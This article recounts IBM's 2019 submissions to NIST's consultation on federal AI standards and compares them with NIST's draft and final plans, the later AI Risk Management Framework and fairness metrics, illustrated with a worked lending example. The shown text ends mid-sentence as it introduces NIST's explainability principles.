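# IBM's 2019 response to NIST's request for information on AI standards

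## The 2019 consultation and IBM's two submissions

In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, wrote a plan for how the federal government should take part in setting technical standards for artificial intelligence. NIST first sought public advice through a request for information (RFI), which the technology company IBM answered in June. In July, IBM proposed five edits to NIST's draft plan. Much of what IBM wanted concerned trustworthy AI, meaning AI with properties that justify relying on it. The properties IBM named were fairness, explainability, robustness and transparency. NIST submitted the final plan on 9 August 2019.

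### What a technical standard is

The final plan, NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), takes its definition of a technical standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish international standards. They define it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A standard might define a term, or specify the format of a data file or the steps of a test.

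Federal agencies also work under a broader definition from Circular A-119, the government policy on standards set by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB 2016). The definition covers definitions of terms, test methods, sampling procedures and measurements of quality, but excludes institutional codes of ethics and professional standards of personal conduct.

IBM asked NIST to work on shared definitions and evaluations rather than technical standards, but under the circular an agreed definition or test method can itself be a standard. The circular does not count a company's published AI ethics principles as a standard, however detailed they are. NIST's RFI, published in the Federal Register (2019), let respondents define "standards" as they wished, provided they made their meaning clear.

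NIST also asked about standards-related tools, which people need to apply a standard or check whether a system meets it. These tools are data sets, metrics, benchmarks, test methods, documented use cases, and software for auditing a system's decisions. NIST cited its Text Retrieval Conference as an example. Since 1992, the conference has given research groups common data and a common way of scoring systems that search text, and more than 250 groups have taken part.

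A tool can later become a standard. NIST developed test methods for emergency response robots, and a committee of the standards body ASTM International then began standardising them. This example could support IBM's preference for tools first and standards later.

### Who writes standards, and what NIST can impose

In the United States the private sector does most of the writing. Companies, researchers, public agencies and other interested parties meet in a standards body and produce what the circular calls a voluntary consensus standard. OMB expects such a body to have five attributes:

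- openness to interested parties
- a balance of interests, with none dominating
- due process, including adequate notice and time to review drafts
- a route for procedural appeals
- consensus, which means general agreement and not necessarily unanimity

Several bodies were already developing AI standards in 2019. ISO and IEC had set up a joint subcommittee, SC 42, in October 2017, and its projects covered AI terminology, bias and an overview of trustworthiness. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had been developing a series on ethical questions since 2016, including projects on transparency and algorithmic bias. Other bodies, such as SAE International for vehicles, worked on standards for a single industry. NIST calls standards that apply across industries "horizontal" and those for one industry "vertical". It declined to give any one body priority.

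A voluntary standard becomes binding only when a law, regulation or contract requires it. Federal agencies matter here because they can cite standards in regulations and purchasing requirements, and a supplier that wants the contract must then comply.

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 and the circular also require agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in place of "government-unique" ones, which the government develops for its own use. OMB allows exceptions where a voluntary standard would conflict with the law or be impractical, for instance because it would serve the agency's needs less well. An agency that uses an exception must report its reasons to OMB through NIST. Few agencies seem to use these exceptions. NIST (2025) counted 83 government-unique standards still in use in place of voluntary ones in fiscal year 2024, excluding those of the Department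 of Defense and NASA, which report differently.

NIST is a non-regulatory agency with little power to compel anyone. StandardsPortal's reference guide *U.S. Standards System* notes that NIST has no control or oversight over other agencies' standards work. According to NIST's *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents*, its job is to guide agencies, coordinate their standards activities and report on progress to OMB each year. It can also send its own experts to standards bodies, build test data, and bring people together to write voluntary guidance.

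The 2019 plan could affect companies, but only indirectly. Even if NIST had copied everything IBM wrote into it, the plan would have given no company a new legal duty, because it consists of recommendations to federal agencies about where to focus their efforts. Those agencies could in turn affect what suppliers must show.

### The executive order and the request for information

On 11 February 2019, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Section 6(d) gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, 180 days to issue a plan for how the government should take part in developing technical standards and related tools to support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems" that use AI.

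The plan had to be consistent with Circular A-119. It also had to cover the government's priority needs for AI standardisation, the standards bodies agencies should seek to join in support of US technical leadership, and the opportunities and challenges for that leadership. The order required NIST to consult the private sector, academia, non-governmental entities and others as appropriate.

In the same section, the President told the director of OMB to write a separate memorandum, also within 180 days, on how agencies should approach regulating AI applications. NIST's consultation was therefore not the place to settle which uses of AI the government should restrict.

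NIST published the RFI on 1 May. It listed 18 topics under three headings, and respondents could also write about anything else that would help.

The first heading covered eight topics on the status of standards and tools and plans for them. NIST asked which standards and tools existed, which were under development and by whom, whether standards bodies were meeting the need in time, and whether particular industries would write their own standards or rely on general ones. In topic 8, the most directly relevant to IBM's concerns, NIST asked what standards and guidance would "establish and advance trustworthy aspects" of AI, and gave accuracy, transparency, security, privacy and robustness as examples. IBM's own list included fairness and explainability, which were not among NIST's examples.

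Under the second heading, on US leadership, NIST asked how urgent the need for AI standards was, where the United States led or lagged, and how it could achieve and keep a leading position.

The third heading covered the government's priorities. NIST asked what federal agencies needed that others might not, how they should divide their effort between general and industry-specific standards, and whether the existing approach, led by the private sector, was adequate. It also asked what the government should do to get useful standards adopted. IBM's proposal that NIST convene stakeholders in effect responded to these questions.

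### The calendar

The timetable was tight.

| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February | The President signs Executive Order 13859 |
| 1 May | NIST publishes the RFI |
| 30 May | NIST holds a public workshop in Gaithersburg, Maryland |
| 31 May | First deadline for RFI comments |
| 4 June | NIST receives IBM's June response |
| 10 June | Extended deadline for RFI comments |
| 2 July | NIST publishes the draft plan |
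| 19 July | Comments on the draft plan fall due; IBM sends its July comments |
| 9 August | NIST submits the final plan, one day before the 180 days run out |

NIST extended the RFI deadline because several parties had asked for more time. It announced the extension in *Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), published in the Federal Register on 4 June, the day IBM's response arrived. IBM had missed the first deadline but responded well before the second.

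Some of NIST's thinking predates IBM's submissions. NIST's *Draft Outline for the AI Standards Federal Engagement Plan* (2019) is dated 24 May, before the workshop. Its title already paired standards with related tools and referred to reliable, robust and trustworthy systems, wording that came from the executive order. These themes in the plan therefore did not originate with IBM.

NIST counted 97 comments on the RFI and more than 400 workshop participants, about 215 in person and 210 by webcast, in the first public draft of *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), dated 2 July. Appendix IV of the final plan repeats both figures. NIST's *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* also has 97 entries, but it lists each submission separately, so the number of organisations is smaller. The Software & Information Industry Association appears three times, and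 Ron Rudnicki's name is on four submissions.

NIST summarised the draft, when announcing it, as four recommended actions: better coordination and knowledge of standards among agencies, research on trustworthiness, partnerships between government and the private sector, and engagement with other countries. NIST kept all four in the final plan.

The second round drew fewer commenters. NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) lists 43 entries, of which 28, including IBM's, are dated 19 July. NIST then had three weeks to read the comments, revise the text and submit it.

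### IBM's two documents

The June response lists two IBM contacts, John R. Smith of the T. J. Watson Research Center and Mark C. O'Riley, a lawyer in the Government and Regulatory Affairs office. In the response, IBM asked NIST to prioritize open frameworks, shared definitions and tools over creating technical standards, arguing that AI was still at an early stage. It wanted NIST to bring stakeholders together to write an "AI accountability framework", a shared set of concepts and guidance on trustworthy AI. It also urged NIST to build on work already under way at ISO, IEC, IEEE and the European Commission, and on NIST's own privacy framework.

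The July comments consist of a letter and a table. Dario Gil, then director of IBM Research, signed the letter, in which IBM (2019) commended NIST for its "thoughtful integration" of the company's earlier input and said it wanted to elaborate on that input. The table contains five edits under Smith's name. One repeats the request for the accountability framework. The others concern practical, outcome-based standards, privacy, a public catalogue of data and data formats, and the documentation of use cases.

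IBM's July edits are easier to trace in the final plan than its June response. For the July round NIST required commenters to use a template, which NIST's *Draft for Public Review* (2019) mentions in its call for comments. The template had fields for a line number, a reason and specific replacement text, and a column for grading each change as editorial, minor or major. IBM submitted five edits and graded them all major. Because each edit gives a line number and replacement text, a reader can compare it with the matching passage of the final plan and see whether it appears there unchanged, appears in altered form, or is missing. The June response argues in general terms, so tracing it takes more judgement.

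### IBM's interest, and the other respondents

IBM sold AI software and services to companies and governments, so it had a commercial stake in the result. If agencies wrote an early and rigid standard into their purchasing rules, a seller might have to redesign its products or lose the business, but common terms and accepted tests could help it reassure cautious customers. In its June response, IBM introduced itself as a leader in AI research, development and application "across a broad set of industries and enterprise domains". It had also released open-source software for measuring fairness and robustness, which NIST later listed among the available tools.

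IBM may well have been right that AI was too young for technical standards. But one would also expect a large seller of AI to prefer guidance first and standards later, so the argument has to be judged on its merits rather than on the company's authority.

NIST also lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Intel, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the technology companies that answered the RFI. Bank of America, the health companies Kaiser Permanente and Anthem, the American Medical Association and a section of the American Bar Association sent comments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the World Institute on Disability wrote on behalf of the public. Standards organisations such as ASTM International and the American National Standards Institute responded, as did researchers concerned with the long-term risks of AI, including the Center for Human-Compatible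 AI at Berkeley. A few individuals also commented.

Because NIST received so many submissions, as well as comments from federal agencies, a similarity between IBM's wording and NIST's is weak evidence of influence when the idea is common. The evidence is stronger when the final plan contains specific wording that IBM supplied in July and that was not in the draft.

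## IBM's request for a shared framework before technical standards

IBM's case in June for putting shared concepts and tools ahead of technical standards rested on a claim about timing.

### The argument in the June response

IBM began by calling AI an emerging general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries can put to many uses. It took the field's rapid progress as "a strong indication that AI is still in an early stage" and concluded that standards written at that stage could become "premature barriers to innovation". The usual worry, known as lock-in, is that a standard could fix a method or test in place just before researchers find a better one, and companies that must comply would have to keep using the old one.

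IBM wanted NIST to work on open frameworks, shared definitions, data sets, metrics and evaluations (organised tests of AI systems) before technical standards. An accountability framework would connect this work, and IBM wanted NIST to develop it with stakeholders, as NIST had done for cybersecurity and was then doing for privacy. Those two frameworks list desirable outcomes, sorted into functions, categories and subcategories, and let each organisation decide how to reach them. An organisation can also write a profile that compares its current practice with its target. IBM expected an AI version to provide a "shared conceptual foundation" for developing tests and data for each aspect of trustworthiness. It expected better testing to support safe deployment.

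The argument is weakest where it infers immaturity from speed. A field can move quickly for decades, and by this reasoning it would never be ready for standards. A better test of readiness is whether experts agree on what to measure. Google (2019) gave a good example of such disagreement in its own response to the RFI. Suppose two groups of borrowers repay loans at different rates. A lender could approve both groups at the same rate, or approve each in proportion to its repayment rate, and people disagree about which is fairer. Anyone writing a technical standard for fairness would have to choose one answer or explain when each applies. This disagreement is a good reason for caution, largely unrelated to how fast the technology is changing.

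It is unclear how much standards work IBM wanted to stop. Standards bodies, not NIST, write most standards, and IBM wanted NIST to keep working with them. Six weeks later, IBM proposed adding a line to the plan about developing "practical and outcome-based" technical standards. The most sensible reading is the narrow one, that IBM did not want the government to act before the standards bodies or push agencies to adopt immature standards.

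### Other respondents on timing

Business Roundtable (2019), an association of chief executives of leading US companies, came closest to IBM's position. It warned against "premature standards setting for still nascent applications". It also made nearly the same proposal as IBM, asking NIST to convene companies, researchers and others on explainability and accountability, using the privacy and cybersecurity frameworks as a model. Its response is dated 10 June, six days after NIST received IBM's.

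The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2019), which represented more than 65 technology companies, wrote more bluntly that the technology "must first be allowed to develop" before anyone tried to standardise it. But it also wrote that industry needed standards for foundational concepts and management practices. These positions are consistent if the warning applies mainly to interoperability standards, which let different companies' products work together. ITI noted that there was little work on these because AI was at an early phase. It wanted NIST to concentrate on SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee.

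Google agreed that AI was at a "very nascent stage" but saw a constructive role for standards. It suggested that NIST define the forms and levels of explainability, and that expert bodies in each sector decide which level an application needs. It also asked the government to explore model cards, which are standardised summaries of a model's main features, origins and intended uses. An agreed format is a modest standard because it does not dictate how anyone builds a model.

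The main argument against waiting came from a joint submission by the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019), with researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They argued that companies develop and adopt standards when customers, reputation or legal liability give them a reason to, and that these incentives are strongest for standards used in market transactions. Safety research may have no immediate buyer, so market demand for safety standards will be lower than society's need for them. They concluded that this need would go unmet without more government involvement.

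IBM offered five ideas, including certificates for models trained to withstand adversarial inputs (inputs designed to fool a model). Another was a scale of explainability, which could take into account who can understand an explanation, how complete it is, and whether it shows what the algorithm did or only rationalises the result afterwards. A third was a process standard for safety, such as a checklist for researchers to complete before implementing a system.

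This is a good argument against waiting for signs that the market is ready, but it does not show that a sound standard was available in 2019. Google reported that even the best defences against adversarial inputs were not yet reliable enough for production use, so a certificate might have implied more reliability than engineers could deliver. The signatories of the joint submission partly allowed for this problem by asking for more fundamental research and favouring standards that set a level of performance over ones that prescribe a design.

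Others pointed out that people were already buying and using AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019) accepted that more general forms of AI were not ready for standardisation. But it noted that an agency choosing between two products cannot easily compare them if the sellers report different benchmarks, and it wanted NIST to develop standards for such assessments. It also thought NIST could bring in a broader range of interests than an industry-led process would, so it disagreed with IBM partly about who should be in charge.

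The Partnership on AI invited policymakers and toolmakers to set standards for any continued or future use of risk assessment tools in criminal justice. IBM's argument doesn't address cases like this, where a scientifically immature technology can still affect whether someone goes free. Waiting for a standard then harms that person, while a bad early standard mostly burdens developers.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2019) urged NIST to start implementing the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the United States had recently endorsed. It also urged NIST to adopt the Universal Guidelines for AI, a statement aimed at limiting risk and protecting human rights. EPIC wanted firmer commitments sooner, but agreement on principles does not mean engineers know how to test whether a system follows them.

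### Timing in the draft and final plans

NIST warned in its draft plan that standards can come too early or too late. A premature standard may not reflect the state of the technology, or may be based on too little technical understanding, and can then impede innovation. A late standard may fail because established companies have already built their infrastructure around something else and have the market power to keep it. NIST kept this passage in the final plan with only small changes.

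IBM had warned only of the first danger, that standards would come too early. The second matters less to a large established company than to a newcomer, which may explain why IBM left it out, although most industry respondents also focused on premature standards.

In both versions, NIST also described some subjects as "more primed for standards development than others". The readier subjects included terminology, data, metrics and performance testing. NIST said safety, risk management and some aspects of trustworthiness, such as explainability and security, were still at a formative stage and needed research first. This was close to IBM's view of those subjects, but NIST thought standards for terminology and metrics could go ahead, whereas IBM had presented definitions and metrics as things to develop instead of standards.

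In the final plan, NIST doubted whether there was yet enough of a scientific and technical basis for standards on ethical and societal questions. It still urged agencies to join standards work early, when participants make the main decisions about scope and leadership. Both versions of the plan also included a counterargument from the Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, which said that if a law requires transparency in judicial decisions, it is hard to judge whether an AI system complies until a standard defines transparency and how to measure it.

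### Edit 1 and the final plan

IBM repeated its request for the framework in July as the first of its five edits. The edit was aimed at line 471 of the draft, a blank line between the recommendations on federal coordination and those on trustworthiness research. IBM wanted NIST to insert a new recommendation there:

- NIST would convene stakeholders to create "an overall AI accountability framework".
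- The framework would give guidance on fairness, explainability, robustness and transparency.
- It would foster "trust-related evaluations, data sets, and metrics".
- NIST would be the suggested lead.

NIST's final plan does not recommend an accountability framework, under that name or another. The closest items cover tools for auditing AI systems, collaboration through challenge problems and testbeds, and research on risk management. None of them commits NIST to writing shared guidance on trustworthy AI.

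One nearby change does resemble the last part of IBM's text. NIST's draft recommended that agencies "develop metrics to assess trustworthy attributes of AI systems", and the final plan expanded this to "metrics and data sets". The addition partly met IBM's request, made in both submissions, for trust-related data sets.

This is weak evidence that IBM caused the change, because Google had also asked for data sets for testing models, and NIST's draft already listed data sets among the necessary tools.

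### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress later directed NIST, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, to work with the public and private sectors on a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). NIST opened a new consultation on 29 July 2021 with a notice in the Federal Register (2021), and described the work as consistent with the 2019 plan and with recommendations from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

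NIST's new project closely resembled what IBM had requested in 2019. NIST said it would follow the approach it had used for the cybersecurity and privacy frameworks, an open process with all interested stakeholders. It wanted common definitions of trustworthiness and a catalogue of outcomes that organisations could use voluntarily, instead of "one-size-fits-all requirements".

In its reply of 7 September, IBM (2021) supported the eight attributes that NIST had proposed for the framework. It also defined the four properties it had named in 2019. Robustness, for example, meant handling abnormal inputs effectively and responding well to deliberate attacks. Transparency meant sharing information about how developers had designed a system, without having to reveal source code or trade secrets.

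In 2019 IBM had wanted the framework to provide a conceptual foundation for explainability, transparency and the other properties. It later advised NIST to begin with practical methods for assessing risk, and to connect them afterwards to "more technical questions like explainability and transparency". It also urged NIST to take account of existing standards work, including a forthcoming ISO standard for managing AI within organisations.

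NIST published a first draft of the framework in 2022. In its comments of 22 April, IBM (2022) called it "very much on the right trajectory" and recommended three changes:

- The definition of risk should include the magnitude of harm as well as its likelihood.
- The framework should distinguish "providers", who develop AI systems, from "owners", who deploy them.
- It should separate risks within an organisation's control from broader societal risks, which IBM thought lay outside the framework's scope.

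NIST issued AI RMF 1.0 in January 2023. Its definition of risk includes the magnitude of the consequences, as IBM had suggested. This is a closer match than anything that followed edit 1, though magnitude and likelihood are also standard parts of the definition of risk in other fields. NIST did not organise the framework around IBM's providers and owners, and it kept harm to society within scope. It also divided the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), although IBM had preferred a simpler sequence of design, development and deployment.

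All four of IBM's properties appear in the framework, but NIST's list is longer.

| IBM's property | NIST's 2021 notice | AI RMF 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A principle, with mitigation of harmful bias listed separately | "Fair, with harmful bias managed" |
| Explainability | A characteristic, paired with interpretability | "Explainable and interpretable" |
| Robustness | A characteristic | Part of "valid and reliable"; resistance to attack comes under "secure and resilient" |
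| Transparency | A principle | "Accountable and transparent" |

The framework's other two characteristics are "safe" and "privacy-enhanced". IBM's four included neither, although IBM mentioned safe testing and NIST's privacy work elsewhere in the June response.

IBM asked for a framework of this general kind in 2019 and NIST later wrote one, but that does not prove IBM influenced NIST. NIST left the proposal out of the 2019 plan and began the AI RMF after Congress told it to. NIST's own cybersecurity and privacy frameworks gave it an obvious pattern to follow, and Business Roundtable had recommended the same pattern. IBM may have helped make the idea familiar, but others did too.

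The AI RMF is voluntary. NIST has added to it since 2023, notably with a 2024 profile for generative AI. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

### IBM's later position on binding rules

Although IBM was cautious about early standards, it supported some regulation. In January 2020, Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc of the IBM Policy Lab published *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed rules that would vary with the risk of a particular use and with a company's role as provider or owner. Low-risk applications would face few requirements, while high-risk ones would face more, such as testing for bias and explaining decisions.

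By 2021 IBM had become more specific. In its September reply to NIST, it listed obligations for high-risk AI that it had set out that May. These included mandatory bias testing for certain uses, such as law enforcement, with continued monitoring and retesting. Owners of the systems with the greatest potential for harm would have to assess the systems' impact before deployment, and the records would have to be detailed enough to audit.

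The same list called for national and international forums to "accelerate consensus" on standards, definitions and benchmarks. In 2019 IBM had asked NIST to hold off on creating technical standards, but two years later it wanted faster agreement on standards. The change makes sense, because a company cannot reliably comply with a duty to test for bias unless people agree on what counts as an adequate test.

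IBM's division of duties reflects its commercial interest. It told NIST that many of its AI products were general-purpose tools that clients trained on their own data. Under its proposal, the duty to assess impact before deployment would often fall on those clients. This makes sense because the organisation using a system usually knows most about the people it will affect. But a client may not be able to examine a tool properly without information that only the provider has.

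In its April 2022 comments, IBM still opposed broad restrictions, saying it favoured transparency over "restrictions or overly prescriptive requirements". It wanted people to know when they were interacting with AI and how the results would be used. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, made a similar argument to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, urging Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

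## Fairness, bias and explainability in IBM's response and in the plan

IBM wanted its accountability framework to cover fairness, explainability, robustness and transparency. It named the four in the executive summary of its June response without defining them, but three links in the response show what it meant. One leads to AI Fairness 360, IBM's toolkit for measuring and reducing bias. Another leads to its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which developers can use to attack and defend their own models. The third leads to a challenge from the credit-scoring company FICO, which gave entrants anonymised applications for home-equity credit and asked them to predict who would repay and to explain their predictions.

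### What IBM meant by the four properties

Alessandro Curioni, who directed IBM's Zurich laboratory, gave a talk called *Trusted AI for Business* at a European standards summit in April 2019. He called the four properties "pillars of trust", phrased each one as a question about a machine's decision, and paired it with something IBM had built.

| Property | Curioni's question | IBM's tool or method |
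|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Is it fair? | AI Fairness 360 |
| Explainability | Is it easy to understand? | Contrastive explanations |
| Robustness | Is it secure? | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox |
| Transparency | Is it accountable? | FactSheets |

Explainability concerns a single decision. A contrastive explanation gives the features whose presence or absence in the input led to that decision. In Curioni's example, a model classifies a handwritten digit as a 3 because the curves are present and a dash is absent. Transparency concerns the system and its supplier. In a FactSheet, the supplier of an AI service reports how it built the service, what the service is for and how the service performed in tests.

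IBM had given fuller examples in its *Response to RFI on National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (October 2018), which answered a different federal request, about the government's plan for AI research. That response lists the same two contacts as the June one. For explainability, IBM described a model that estimates the probability that a skin lesion is melanoma. A probability alone is of little use to a doctor or patient when the stakes are that high, so the system also has to explain how and why it reached its output. Such explanations were becoming harder to produce as neural networks grew to hundreds of layers and hundreds of millions of weights.

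IBM illustrated fairness with commercial face recognition that worked less well for people of some ages, genders and races. For robustness, it described poisoning, where wrong samples get into the training data by accident or through an attack.

In the same document, IBM wrote that "new standards and benchmarks are needed" for these properties and suggested that organisations like NIST could do more to support them. It criticised NIST's own Face Recognition Vendor Test, which measured how often systems failed to match two pictures of the same person, for not adequately addressing fairness. Seven months later, IBM asked NIST to postpone technical standards. By January 2020, according to Route Fifty's *IBM calls for AI standards, regulation* (2020), it wanted companies and governments to develop standards to eliminate bias.

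The charitable explanation is that IBM used the word "standards" loosely. In 2018 it grouped standards with benchmarks and shared data sets such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and in June 2019 it was still asking for benchmarks and data sets. But the June response alone gives the impression that IBM thought fairness and explainability were too immature for standards, which doesn't fit very well with its other statements.

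### How a fairness metric works

Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, define a fairness metric as "a quantification of unwanted bias in training data or models". To calculate one, a developer has to say which outcome is favourable (getting a loan, for instance) and which attribute, such as race or gender, divides people into the groups to compare. Four of the toolkit's metrics are enough to show the difficulty:

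- Disparate impact is one group's approval rate divided by the other's. Equal treatment gives 1.
- Statistical parity difference uses the same two rates but subtracts them. Equal treatment gives 0.
- Equal opportunity difference compares true positive rates. In lending, the true positive rate is the share of people who would repay who get a loan.
- Average odds difference is the mean of two gaps: the gap in true positive rates, and the gap in false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of people who would not repay who get a loan anyway.

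Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B apply for loans, and 50 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. Suppose also that the lender predicts repayment perfectly and approves exactly those 80 people. Everyone who would repay gets a loan, so the true positive rate is 1 in both groups and the equal opportunity difference is 0, which means the lender is perfectly fair by that metric.

However, the approval rates are 0.5 and 0.3, so the statistical parity difference is −0.2 and the disparate impact is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. US agencies have a rule of thumb for hiring, the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. People who measure fairness often apply the same threshold outside hiring, and this lender falls below it even though it made no mistakes.

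The lender could reach 0.8 in two ways. The differences in the table are group B's rate minus group A's.

| Lender's policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Disparate impact | Equal opportunity difference | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly those who would repay | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Also approve 10 people in B who would not repay | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.07 |
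| Turn away 13 people in A who would repay | 37 | 30 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The second policy costs the lender money and probably hurts the ten borrowers too, since they default. The third turns away 13 people who would have repaid.

No sensible policy gets a perfect score on all four metrics. Suppose the lender approves a share *t* of the people who would repay and a share *f* of those who would not. Perfect scores on average odds and equal opportunity would require the same *t* and *f* for both groups. The approval rate is then 0.5*t* + 0.5*f* in group A and 0.3*t* + 0.7*f* in group B. These rates are equal only if *t* = *f*, so that people who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who would not.

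### Why one fairness standard was hard to write

Real lenders have no such foresight, and their mistakes create more ways for metrics to disagree. Bellamy and colleagues cite a public argument over software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the software wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, which made the software, replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. The two sides were using different metrics, and they could not have settled which one mattered by improving the software.

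At the time there were at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness in the research literature, and researchers had proved that no system can satisfy all of them at once. IBM's team responded by offering a choice of more than 71 metrics in the first version of the toolkit because, as its creators put it, "there is no one best metric relevant for all contexts". They thought the choice should depend on knowledge of the subject and on the user's worldview. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reports that people often praise the toolkit for this breadth.

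The toolkit also had nine algorithms for reducing bias. Some change the training data, some change how the model learns from it, and some adjust the finished model's predictions. Adjusting predictions is the easiest to add to an existing system because it doesn't require retraining the model. A developer has to decide what counts as fair before any of these algorithms can help.

Bad data is a further problem. IBM later told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority that machine learning is always a form of statistical discrimination, and that this becomes objectionable when it gives privileged groups a systematic advantage. IBM blamed prejudice in the labels, or samples with too many or too few people from some group. A metric can't detect prejudice in the labels if it treats them as correct. In the loan example, someone had to decide who "would repay", and a lender's records only cover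 people who got loans.

All this supports IBM's caution about a standard with a single metric and pass mark, but it is a much weaker argument against standardising the metrics themselves. Disparate impact is a ratio, and IBM's researchers had already written it into software that anyone could download. A standards body could have fixed the formulas, or required sellers to report several metrics, and left lawmakers to decide what ratio is acceptable in lending or hiring.

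### The changed lists of trust characteristics

In the draft plan, NIST listed accuracy, reliability, robustness, security, explainability, safety and privacy among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and noted that people were still debating what belonged on the list. In the final plan, NIST listed accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety and accountability, and dropped the remark about the debate.

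| IBM's property | Draft list | Final list |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Missing | Missing, but "objectivity" is new |
| Explainability | Included | Included |
| Robustness | Included | "Resiliency" in its place |
| Transparency | Missing | Missing, but "accountability" is new |

Dropping robustness from the list matters less than it seems, because in many of the final plan's recommendations NIST wrote "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" where the draft had only "trustworthy". A footnote in the draft also had a second, slightly different list that already used "resiliency".

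Fairness is the more interesting omission, because two commenters had asked for it by name. The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) proposed adding "fairness and accountability" to the list, arguing that algorithmic bias had made fairness central to trustworthy AI. Of the two, NIST added only accountability. MITRE (2019), a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, also asked for fairness, saying that people must perceive AI as fair and unbiased.

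The draft's list included neither fairness nor transparency, but IBM did not ask NIST to change it. In its July letter, IBM praised the draft for including ideas that it had "long championed", and listed fairness first among the foundations of trustworthy AI. IBM did include all four properties in two of its proposed edits, one on the accountability framework and one on documenting use cases.

NIST may have used "objectivity" in place of "fairness". Pozza and Ruff (2019) wrote in *NIST’s Plan for Federal AI Standards Points to Industry Involvement*, a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, that objectivity appeared to cover bias. But objectivity and fairness aren't interchangeable. The lender with perfect foresight is as objective as a lender can be, and its approval ratio is still 0.6. NIST doubted whether there was enough science for standards on ethical questions, so it may have preferred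 a word that sounds like something a laboratory can measure, but it didn't explain its choice in the plan.

On accountability, the plan comes closer to what IBM wanted. Curioni had explained transparency with the question "Is it accountable?" In both versions of the plan, NIST called for auditing tools that record how a system was built and tested, and FactSheets serve a similar purpose. But the joint submission included an explicit request for accountability, so NIST did not need IBM's suggestion.

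Elsewhere, both versions of the plan call for standards that are "sensitive to ethical considerations, identifying and minimizing bias", but they don't specify which bias or how to measure it. In the final plan, NIST also added "abilities, disabilities, diversity" to a line about human values, though IBM had not requested this. Explainability is on both lists, even though NIST considered standards for it to be at a formative stage.

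### IBM's work in Appendix III

The draft and final versions of the plan both have an appendix of tools. The draft listed three from IBM, and NIST added two more in the final version.

| Tool | In the draft? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Yes | Scores a machine translation by how many short runs of words it shares with human translations |
| AI Fairness 360 | Yes | Measures differences between groups or individuals and offers ways to reduce them |
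| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Yes | Runs attacks on a model, applies defences and measures how well the model holds up |
| CLEVER | No | Estimates how small a change to an input could change a neural network's answer |
| CROWN | No | Proves that no change below a certain size can change the answer |

BLEU measures quality and has little to do with trust. The other four cover fairness and robustness. NIST did not list FactSheets or the FICO challenge. Its entry for explainability was a research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

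CLEVER and CROWN address nearly the same question, but CLEVER gives an estimate and CROWN gives a guarantee. The guarantee is valuable because of a problem IBM described in 2018. Engineers usually tested a model against the best attacks they knew, which showed nothing about attacks they didn't know, and researchers often broke new defences before the papers describing them were formally published.

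CROWN avoids that problem, but engineers using it still need a way to measure whether a change is "small", a difficulty IBM also raised. The usual mathematical distances match human perception poorly, and they are even less meaningful for malware, where one altered instruction could matter more than a thousand others. A robustness standard would have faced much the same problem as a fairness standard, because there were many precise measures but no agreement on whether they measured the right thing.

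The most likely route by which CLEVER and CROWN reached the plan was a message from Calypso AI (2019), a new company selling tools for testing AI, though NIST also took suggestions from federal agencies and others. Calypso AI wrote to NIST on the day IBM sent its July comments, and named CROWN, CLEVER and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox as useful IBM releases. It also recommended FactSheets, which NIST did not add. IBM's own comments mention neither CLEVER nor CROWN, so IBM probably did not get them into the plan.

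IBM's June response may have had more effect on the draft's appendix. Besides the two toolkits, it linked to the image collections MNIST, CIFAR, ImageNet and Pascal VOC and to NIST's own tests for searching text and video. All of these are in the appendix, but they were well known, so other respondents could easily have suggested them.

Inclusion in the appendix meant little in any case. NIST introduced the entries as examples from respondents, agencies and other stakeholders, and they include AnTuTu, an app for checking the speed of Android phones. Microsoft (2019) pointed out that very few of the tools were candidates for standardisation and asked NIST to remove the words "for AI standardization" from the appendix's title, which NIST did. The listing shows that NIST knew about IBM's tools and thought readers might want to know about them, but not that it had tested them, preferred them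 to rivals or accepted IBM's idea of fairness.

### NIST's later work on explainability

NIST returned to explainability in 2020 with a draft report that set out four principles:

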